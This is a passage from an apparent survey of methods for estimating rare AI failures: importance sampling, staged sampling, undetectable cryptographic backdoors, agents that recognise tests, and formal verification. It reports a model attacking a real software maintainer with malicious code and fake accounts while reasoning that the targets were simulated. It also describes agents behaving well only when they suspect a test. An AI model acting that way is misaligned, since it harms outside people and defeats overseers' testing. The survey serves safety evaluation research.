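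Now suppose the agent also fails on one in 100,000 of the requests that have none of the three features. These requests make up 97% of real use but only an eighth of the tests, so each of these failures has a weight of about 7.8. The true failure rate is then about 10.7 in a million, but 800 tests have only a 0.1% chance of including one of the new failures. The estimate stays at about one in a million, eleven times too low, unless the tests include such a failure, in which case it jumps to about 1%, 900 times too high. Over endless repeats the estimates would average out to the true rate, but no single estimate is close to it.

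The typical error, as a multiple of the true rate, is

√{[(1 − *r*) + χ²] / (*rn*)}

where *r* is the share of tests that the agent fails. χ² measures how unevenly the new distribution boosts different failures, and is zero if it boosts them all by the same factor. In the first example, *r* is 1/8 and χ² is 0, so the typical error is about 9%. In the second, χ² is about 82,000, and the typical error is 29 times the true rate.

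The tester usually gets no warning of this, because all the failures in the sample have the same small weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, stress that a tester can't tell from the weights of observed failures whether the unobserved ones have been covered. They apply importance sampling to a model's replies by keeping the request fixed and having a changed copy of the model write the answers. The weight of a reply is then a product of one ratio for each token. If the copy gives every token of a harmful 100-token reply 10% less probability than the original does, that reply has a weight of about 38,000.

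### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by modern standards. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token, which happened on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure the true rates, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

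They tried two forms of importance sampling. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token favoured the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find tokens that mattered only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

*Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the model's activations and calculates how often they would reach the region where the model outputs the target token, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. The more successful of two versions splits the final activation into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts have unusual values, and each unusual value occurs on one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain six or seven examples of each, but probably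 no input with both. If the parts are independent, the rate is one in 100 million. The method pairs every first part with every second part, which turns *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones.

Both forms of importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, which in turn did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find failures, and in some systems nobody can. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output would take far more computing than anyone has. But the chance of that output is easy to estimate, because we can treat the bits as random and get one in 2²⁵⁶.

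If developers can calculate how an estimated failure rate depends on the model's weights, they can use the estimate in training as well as testing, by training the model to lower it. Adversarial training is the special case where the estimate comes from importance sampling, since that estimate stays at zero until the search finds a failing input to train on. Activation extrapolation might give a nonzero estimate, such as one in ten million, before anyone has seen a failure, and training could then lower it.

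Wu and Hilton proposed this kind of training but did not try it. The model could learn to break the estimator's assumptions instead of failing less often. For example, training might make the two parts of the activation depend on each other, so that the estimate falls while the true failure rate stays the same.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Chat models choose their replies partly at random, so a model that answers a request safely once may answer it harmfully on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave five open-weight models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without disguising them, and compared each model's most probable answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

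| Model | Requests with a harmful most probable answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers made a less safe copy of each model by partly removing a direction in its activations associated with refusing as it wrote its answers. The copy produces harmful answers much more often, and importance sampling corrects for the difference. Removing more of the direction produces more failures but also makes the importance weights more uneven. The method can limit the unevenness by blending the copy's probabilities with the original's, or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens.

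This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The evidence is weakest at such low rates, because the researchers compared their estimates with samples of 10,000 ordinary answers, which would contain only about one failure.

The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but one ordinary rewording raised it to 19%. A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of a low rate for others.

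Yang and colleagues train the copy instead of altering its activations. The training makes failures more common and penalizes the copy for moving too far from the original. Failures are too rare to learn from at first, so the training rewards something related. To study an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, for example, a tester could reward any output that contains a delete command. Rewarding some safe outputs as well does little harm, because the tester discards them later. But if the reward misses a common way of failing, the copy may rarely fail that way, and those failures will have enormous weights.

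The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with rates as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. After training, each estimate on GPT-2 took 128 samples. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate. The researchers chose events whose rates they could check independently, so this precision may not carry over to something as complicated as sabotage.

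### Splitting a rare event into stages

Staged sampling divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine stages, each of which a tenth of the samples from the stage before will reach. If *s* is a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing, and *L*₁, *L*₂, … *L*_K are increasing thresholds, the last of which is failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ *L*_K | *s* ≥ *L*_{K−1})

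Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this in July to the same small transformers and target tokens that Wu and Hilton had used. Their method works on activations rather than text:

1. Draw a set of activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, and score each by how far the target token trails the model's first choice.
2. Set a threshold that only the best-scoring activations pass, and record the share that passes.
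3. Replace the others with copies of those that passed.
4. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes them below the threshold.
5. Repeat until the target token becomes the first choice, then multiply the recorded shares.

How well the method did depended on how the researchers scored mistakes. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of one in 100,000 causes a false alarm, while an estimate of one in ten million hides a danger. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule penalised underestimates more heavily but broke down when an estimate was zero. They had therefore adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which testers of a real agent wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu's alternative needs no such adjustment:

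loss = ∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*

Here *q* is the true rate and *p* is the estimate. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when *p* is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, a tenfold underestimate produces about as much loss as a tenfold overestimate. When α is 2, it produces nearly five times as much.

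With α at 1.5, the staged method did better than all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. With α at 2, activation extrapolation did better than the staged method because activation extrapolation tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Even the better methods could be far off for individual tokens, with errors whose standard deviation ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The true rates were also uncertain, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

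Staged sampling on activations avoids compute-intensive gradient calculations through the whole model, but it takes many steps in sequence and so uses more compute than activation extrapolation. It can also reach activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates don't certify that a model is safe.

Testers can use stages without seeing inside a model if they can score its replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses stages to estimate how often models give excessively long replies. The method uses a separate model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which serve as prompts. It then keeps the prompts that produce the longest replies, varies them and repeats the process. The estimates took as few as 200 queries, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet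 4.6. Reply length suits this method because a 2,000-word reply is measurably closer to a 3,000-word limit than a 200-word reply is, whereas an agent may show no such progress before it deletes a folder.

### Moving samples to promising partial outputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) described a way to sample rare outputs without making a less safe copy of the model. The original model writes many replies at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups similar partial replies together, at first usually by their activations, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It adjusts the replies' weights so that each group keeps its share of the total probability.

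Suppose 1,000 replies are under way, and 10 of them have taken a dark turn. The method generates 500 continuations from each group. The dark group still has 1% of the total probability, so each of its continuations has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If five of them end in a failure, they add 0.0001 to the estimate. Ordinary sampling would have continued each of the 10 dark replies only once, and probably none would have failed.

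The first test used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. In 1,048,576 ordinary samples from one opening, about 12 stories in a million were toxic. The new method used 14,336 samples per run, and the average of 40 runs was within 1% of that rate. But single runs had a standard deviation of 21 in a million, larger than the rate itself, so one run could easily be far off. The best versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that grouped stories only by how toxic they already were did worse than ordinary sampling, probably because the early text gives little sign of how a story will end.

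The researchers also tested two larger chat models on StrongREJECT requests. For requests about illegal goods, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 0.25% of 10,000 ordinary samples. The new method estimated 0.31% from 1,024 samples, while Angell and colleagues' earlier method estimated 0.57%. These failures are common enough for ordinary sampling to find, so the experiment doesn't show how well the new method would estimate one-in-a-million failures in larger models.

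Testers can also reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, the true rate rose from 44 to 289 per million. Estimates from the existing samples were within 1–14% of the new rate. But the estimate from samples drawn with a less safe copy of the model was 58% too low, because the researchers had tuned that copy to produce the original kind of failure.

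### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

The methods so far estimate the rate of one specified event. Developers also need to know how bad the worst request will be among the millions that users send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a small test produces no failures, these probabilities can show that some requests come closer to causing one than others.

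Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values often follow a power law:

−log Q(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose Q is one in a million for *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 for *n* = 1,000. With logarithms to base 10, the left side has fallen from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in *n*. The forecast for the worst request in 10,000 is then about 0.2%. For the worst in 100,000 it is 1.7%, and for the worst in a million it is 6.5%.

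The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But across all the test sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. About a third of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests rather than the riskiest ten. The forecasts also did well for multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

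Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because repeated sampling took too much computation. Importance sampling can now estimate the chance of any harmful answer more efficiently. Angell and colleagues used such estimates in a similar forecast, which accurately predicted the worst cases among held-out requests.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times as large as the test. A company that tests 1,000 requests and expects a billion would be extrapolating a millionfold, a thousand times beyond that range. The forecast also assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. If attackers learn which requests nearly work and improve them, the worst case will arrive sooner than forecast.

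### Choosing the inputs and the test for failure

Every estimate applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, even if that is a single request with random replies. Eshra and colleagues found that the same model's failure rate varied greatly with the distribution of prompts, so they present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not to predict how often users will see failures. Past conversations are a more realistic source of inputs, though they don't cover new uses or attacks.

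Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model could receive after release. A tester could then ask whether a model that behaves well in tests would ever cause a catastrophe elsewhere. This would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident. It would also require much better estimates than those from the small transformers, because a given dangerous situation might have a probability far below one in a billion.

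The methods also need a program to recognise failures in thousands of outputs. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a one-in-a-million failure will look at least a hundred times as common as it is. For an agent, the program also has to run the tools and simulate the user's replies, and any mistake in the simulation affects the estimate. Testers may therefore get more reliable estimates for a narrow event that software can check, such as deleting a protected folder, than for a broad one, such as "acting against the user's interests".

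## Failures that no search can be relied on to find

Only a search that tries every input is certain to find every failure, and there are far too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. A billion computers that each tried a billion messages a second would need about 3 × 10⁶⁸ years to try them all. Twenty tokens make roughly one sentence, and an agent may read a million tokens in a single task.

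Testers can find a failure without trying every input. Nobody could check every position in Go, but an adversary still found KataGo's weakness with rings of stones, because its wins against weaker versions of KataGo guided its search. A directed search like this works when smaller successes lead towards the failure. Some failures may have no such successes leading to them, or may take too many steps to reach.

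Christiano gives an example in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching finds the first 24 failures, and searching with a thousand times as much computing power finds only ten more. After release, a million copies of the agent may run for a year. If use exposes failures at the same rate as testing, users will meet 44 failures, including 20 that a year of testing missed. The numbers are invented, but Christiano thinks the problem is realistic because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

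Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that testers could know when they had found every way an agent could fail catastrophically. Missing even one could lead to a catastrophe. Shah finds it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find every such failure, but thinks it would be much harder to give a strong argument that it had.

### Triggers that testers can recognise but not produce

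Christiano's example of a trigger that search can't find uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of bits called a hash. A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Anyone can check a collision in a fraction of a second by hashing both files, but finding one should take more computing than anyone has. If an agent misbehaves only when it is given a collision, the red team can't make it fail, even if the team knows that a collision is the trigger.

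The example no longer works with SHA-1, a once-standard hash function, because researchers published a SHA-1 collision in 2017 and testers can now show it to the agent. The example needs a stronger function such as SHA-256, for which a brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ hashes, or ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ hashes a second. Such triggers matter because an agent with a SHA-1 trigger could have passed every test in 2016 and begun to fail the next year, although the agent itself had not changed.

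An agent may also meet everyday inputs that testers can't produce. For example, another company's digital signature on a payment order is easy to check, but testers can't create a valid one without that company's help. They could only describe such an order to the overseer, as in relaxed adversarial training.

### The chance of hitting a random trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how likely testers are to find a trigger if they can only send inputs and read replies. Suppose the trigger covers a share ε of inputs, and the agent behaves exactly like a safe one on all the others. In the worst case,

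P(at least one of *m* queries hits the trigger) ≤ *m*ε

This holds even if the testers choose each query after studying all the earlier replies. If each input is assigned to the trigger independently at random, with probability ε, then a normal reply to one input gives no information about any other. Each new query therefore has the same chance of success, however the testers choose it. The chance that at least one of *m* queries succeeds is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is *m*ε.

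If ε is one in a million, 100,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of finding the trigger. By the rule of three, random sampling needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of finding it.

Missing the trigger also spoils any estimate of how much harm the agent will do. Let δ be the share of real requests that contain the trigger, and L the extra harm it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If testers draw *m* random tests and can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one beforehand, their estimate for at least one of the two will be wrong on average by at least

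(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

With 100,000 tests, ε = one in a million, δ = 10% and L = 1, the average error is at least 2.3 percentage points.

A trigger can be rare in tests but common in use for ordinary reasons. In Srivastava's example, developers rarely test a self-driving car in snow, and someone then drives it in a snowy region. Testers who thought of snow could look for that failure directly, but no tester can target the random trigger. For the same reason, the random trigger covers, on average, the same small share of real requests as of test requests. That share may still be too large, as student B's rare file deletions showed.

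To make a trigger both hidden from skilled testers and common in use, someone needs information that the testers lack. Srivastava shows how this could work with a function *f* that is easy to compute but can be reversed only by someone who holds a secret. Each input has two parts, *x* and π, and the agent misbehaves when *f*(π) = *x*. Testers who try random pairs will almost never meet this condition. Someone with the secret can calculate a matching π for any *x*, so every request after release could contain the trigger.

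The proof fails if testers can compute *f*. They could then choose any π, calculate *f*(π) and use the result as *x*, which sets off the trigger at once. Since the agent must contain *f* to check its inputs, testers with the weights might be able to extract it.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove stronger results about backdoors. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company then sells customers a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

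The first method works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The altered model checks whether small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original model.

If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the private key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This holds even for testers who can query both models, so differential testing would find nothing. Catching a few dishonest customers wouldn't help much either, because their applications don't reveal how to make another that triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the backdoor so that further training with gradient descent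 leaves it intact.

Testers who examine the weights might still notice the signature check. A second method hides the backdoor from them too, but only in much simpler models. These are either models that learn only how to combine random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input, or networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers. Testers can have the weights and all the training data and still be unable to distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

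In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extend this to neural networks trained by any method, provided the trainer then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation rewrites a program to do the same thing with code that is extremely hard to understand. They also adapt the method to language models, under a further assumption about hiding messages in text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A buyer could also refuse an obfuscated network, and a company testing its own agent has no reason to obfuscate it first.

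| Work | Models covered | What testers can see | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first method | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second method | Random Fourier features; networks with one hidden layer of random units | Weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard |
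| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks after obfuscation | Weights and design | One-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation exist |

All these proofs apply to testers with realistic amounts of computing, and they depend on unproven assumptions. Such assumptions sometimes fail. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Testers might be able to expose a backdoor that depends on a weakened scheme, but whoever plants the next one can choose a stronger scheme.

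The danger to a distilled agent is greatest if an outsider supplies the student's starting weights, because the student is unlikely to learn a signature check from its teacher through ordinary training data.

### Agents that recognise tests

An agent that can tell when someone is testing it can pass its tests and fail later, even without a planted secret. Christiano replies that an agent can act only on what it observes, so testers just need to create a situation that the agent can't distinguish from a real opportunity for disaster. For example, they can use a fake bank account if it looks the same as a real one.

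The match doesn't have to be perfect. If every situation the agent could observe in use is at least 1/*k* as likely in the tests, then

P(failure in a test) ≥ P(failure in use) / *k*

With *k* at 10, an agent that fails one in 1,000 real tasks must fail at least one in 10,000 tests. But if the agent waits for something that testers can't fake, such as a hash collision, no value of *k* is large enough. A cautious agent could also pass without recognising any particular test, by behaving well until it was confident that it wasn't being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges a similar gap in its sabotage tests. Sophisticated models might sabotage work only when confident of success, and the tests might not catch that.

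In July 2026, one of the institute's tests went wrong because a model made the opposite mistake. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, while its reasoning described the people it was attacking as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

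In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident for the institute, without giving the model internet access. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the code. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

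The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model carry on. They suspect that training had favoured reasoning that helps to finish a task, but their evidence is indirect. Whatever the cause, testers can't rely on asking an agent whether an action would be wrong, because its answer may not match what it does.

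The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the later models' reasoning. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the later models were safer or just better at recognising the test.

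An agent's suspicions can bias a test in either direction. The test will overstate the danger if the agent takes risks it would avoid in real use because it believes its surroundings are fake, and understate it if the agent is more careful than usual because it believes someone is judging its behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, because models can also mistake real use for a simulation. They cite OpenAI, which found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

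Most of this evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not show the real cause of their actions.

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the method, which keeps the beginning of a past conversation and has the new model write the next reply. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that models suspect a test about as often in these simulations as in real use.

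For ordinary conversations, this comes close to meeting Christiano's condition. The condition is harder to meet for agents, because testers also have to simulate the files, websites and programs that the agent uses.

### Blurring or simplifying what the agent sees

A trigger can't affect an agent that never sees it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before the model reads it, which can destroy a hidden signature. The defender has to know roughly how large a change the attacker will make to the input. An attacker who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that survives it, and adding enough noise to stop that backdoor might make the model useless.

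For text, developers could have another program reword each message. This would break a signature hidden in the exact characters of an email, but not a trigger that depends on the meaning, such as a mention of a merger.

A stricter approach replaces the message with a short form. If the form has six fields, each with ten possible values, there are only a million ways to fill it in, so testers could try them all instead of guessing where the failures are. An agent that chooses its replies partly at random would still need several tests for each combination. A form can also leave out file names, dates and other clues that the agent might use to recognise a test.

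The agent also loses useful information. If the form has no field for a change of bank details, the agent can't notice that an invoice asks for payment to a new account. Adding fields restores some of its ability but quickly increases the number of possible forms: 20 fields with ten values each give 10²⁰. A program also has to read the original message and fill in the form. Attackers can try to fool that program instead of the agent, so testers have to include it in the system under test.

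### Looking for the machinery of a failure

Testers who can read the model's internals may not need to find the trigger. Christiano argues that a malign failure requires intelligence, because the agent has to pursue a bad goal competently. Training makes a part of the model intelligent only by using it on training data and improving the results. The parts that would carry out a malign failure must therefore be active during training, under conditions where they produce good behaviour. If so, testers can study the model on inputs they already have.

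He compares this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem, so tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

Shah at first took the argument to assume that a model can't behave intelligently outside its training data, an assumption he wasn't confident in. Christiano replied that he meant only that the intelligent parts of the model must do something during training, since that is what makes them intelligent. Shah accepted this, but he also doubted that inspection could provide a guarantee, because nobody can be sure the tools will reveal every possible failure in a form people understand.

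The argument also doesn't cover failures that need little intelligence. Deleting a folder takes one command, and a planted backdoor may only have to reverse a decision. The argument applies better to test recognition, because an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test probably also uses that suspicion during training.

Even a fairly accurate detector has trouble with rare triggers. Suppose a program reads the model's activations and flags inputs that seem to put it into a dangerous state. Let α₀ be the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly clears, α₁ the share of triggering inputs that it correctly flags, and *q* the share of all inputs that it flags. As Srivastava shows, the estimated share of triggering inputs is

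(*q* − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

If α₀ is 90%, α₁ is 80% and the detector flags 12% of inputs, the estimate is about 2.9%. But if only one input in a million contains the trigger, a million inputs will produce about 100,000 false alarms and probably one real one. Testers also can't measure α₁ for a trigger they have never set off.

Christiano warns against repeatedly training away whatever failures the inspection reveals. After many rounds, the only failures left may be ones people can't understand. If developers are unsure of their tools and find a possible catastrophic failure, he thinks they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

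### Worst cases and ordinarily trained models

Srivastava's random triggers and Goldwasser and colleagues' signatures are deliberate worst cases. Srivastava states that the bounds don't imply that typical models contain hidden triggers. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce a signature check by chance, because training improves a model in small steps and a partial signature check is no more useful than none.

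Testers have found many failures in ordinarily trained models that were much easier to reach. DFLARE needed about 25 tries to make an image classifier and its compressed copy disagree, and after repairs to the Go program KataGo, related attacks still worked. This is some reason for optimism, but the evidence is biased because testers can only report the failures they found, which would exclude any that gave them no clues to follow.

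An agent with tools also doesn't need a signature check in its weights, because it can run one with a single command. In one of the institute's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of what appeared to be GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It reasoned that no simulation could have a genuine certificate, and wrongly concluded that the site was real. The simulator had made up the result of the check. In another run, Anthropic's Opus 5 considered the possibility that the result was made up.

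Testers can fool an agent in this way as long as it depends on tools they control. If the agent could do the calculation itself, the testers would need a genuine signature to convince it.

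## Proving properties of the compressed model

A test checks one input, so a trigger that covers few enough inputs can survive any affordable number of tests. *Formal verification* deals with a whole region of inputs at once, by calculating from the network's weights what its outputs could be. For a network N and a region X, the verifier tries to prove that

N(x) has the required property for every x in X

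The region might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the property might be that N still outputs "stop sign". A proof rules out every failure inside the region, including any that someone planted, but gives no information about inputs outside it.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an error that gradient search can miss. A gradient search with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no way to make a small classifier misread a handwritten 8. An exhaustive search, with the same limit on changes to the image, found a version that the classifier read as a 2.

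### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The simplest way to cover a region is *interval bound propagation*, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each number in the next layer. If μ holds the centres of the ranges and *r* their half-widths, then a layer that computes W*x* + *b* turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + *b* and *r*′ = |W|*r*

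where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder whenever a small network's output *y* exceeds 0.5. The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that each lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Each input has centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5, so *x*₁ − *x*₂ has centre 0 and half-width 1, which puts it between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 2. The output then has centre −0.5 and half-width 1.5, so it lies between −2 and 1. Since 1 is more than 0.5, the verifier can't rule out a deletion.

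This is a false alarm, because *y* never exceeds 0. It could reach 1 only if *h*₁ were 1 while *h*₂ was 0. But *h*₁ is 1 only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and then *h*₂ is 1 as well. The method keeps a separate range for each number, so it doesn't account for *h*₁ and *h*₂ depending on the same inputs.

Splitting the region can remove the false alarm. If *x*₁ is at most 0.5, then *h*₁ is at most 0.5 and *h*₂ is at least 0. If *x*₁ is at least 0.5, then *h*₁ is at most 1 and *h*₂ is at least 0.5. In both halves *y* is at most 0.5, so the agent never deletes the folder.

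Larger networks need far more splitting. Halving the range of every pixel once in a 784-pixel image produces about 10²³⁶ regions. Verifiers therefore split selectively, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with network size. Many stop at a time limit and return "unknown", which may mean that the network is unsafe or only that the bounds are loose.

### The overseer as a specification

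Verification requires a mathematical statement of the property. That is easy to write for "the output never exceeds 0.5", but nobody can write a formula for "the agent never acts against its user's interests". In 2018, Christiano wrote that this problem at first seemed a worse obstacle than the complexity of the networks.

He proposed using a model of the overseer as the specification. A network is itself a formula, though a very long one, so a verifier can compare one network with another. The model of the overseer never has to serve users, so it can be much slower than the agent, and verification could then carry its reliability over to a fast model. With amplification, the process would go like this:

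1. Developers obtain a slow model of the person H that they have good reason to trust.
2. They combine copies of it into a model of the amplified overseer.
3. They train a fast model M and prove that it never gives an answer that the slow model would judge catastrophic.
4. They give the model of H access to M, which produces a stronger overseer, and use that as the specification for the next M.

The first model in this chain has no predecessor that can be used to verify it. Christiano suggested starting with a narrow range of questions or with weaker models, for which a guarantee may be easier to obtain. Developers might also be able to start with a simple, explicit set of rules for reasoning instead of a person.

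The choice of property also matters because small errors can build up. Suppose developers prove only that each M stays within 0.01 of its overseer's numerical answers, and each later overseer adds up ten of the previous M's replies. The first M is off by at most 0.01, but the next overseer can be off by 0.1, the second M by 0.11, and the third M by 1.11. A proof about catastrophic answers avoids this build-up only if small errors in M's replies can't change the overseer's verdict.

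Shah objected that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting this one would take a lot of resources, and developers would somehow have to extend it to every possible input. Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower. Shah granted this but still expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training, with the ratio growing as the agent's environment became more complex. Christiano wasn't sure that this holds in general. Verification might add little to the computation needed for training if the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that any given model is close to one that has it, and if the task itself uses nearly all of the model's capacity.

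He also considered doing without a full specification. In the tiny network, using interval bounds amounts to letting an attacker choose *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately, including combinations that no input produces. If even this attacker can't push *y* above 0.5, an attacker limited to real inputs can't either. Developers could likewise extend a catastrophe detector to cover impossible internal states of an agent, then search those states for failures. Finding none would be statistical evidence, not a proof.

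### Proving that two networks agree

Equivalence is the simplest property that uses one network, here the original, as the specification for another. The verifier tries to prove that the compressed copy's outputs differ from the original's by no more than ε for every input in the region.

Bounding each network separately works badly. Suppose the original multiplies an input between 0 and 10 by 1, and the copy multiplies it by 0.98. The outputs lie between 0 and 10 and between 0 and 9.8, so the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 10. The real difference is 0.02 times the input, which is at most 0.2. *Differential verification* bounds the difference directly, layer by layer. If Δ is the difference so far and *y* holds the copy's activations, then a layer with weights W₁ in the original and W₂ in the copy produces

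Δ′ = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)*y* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

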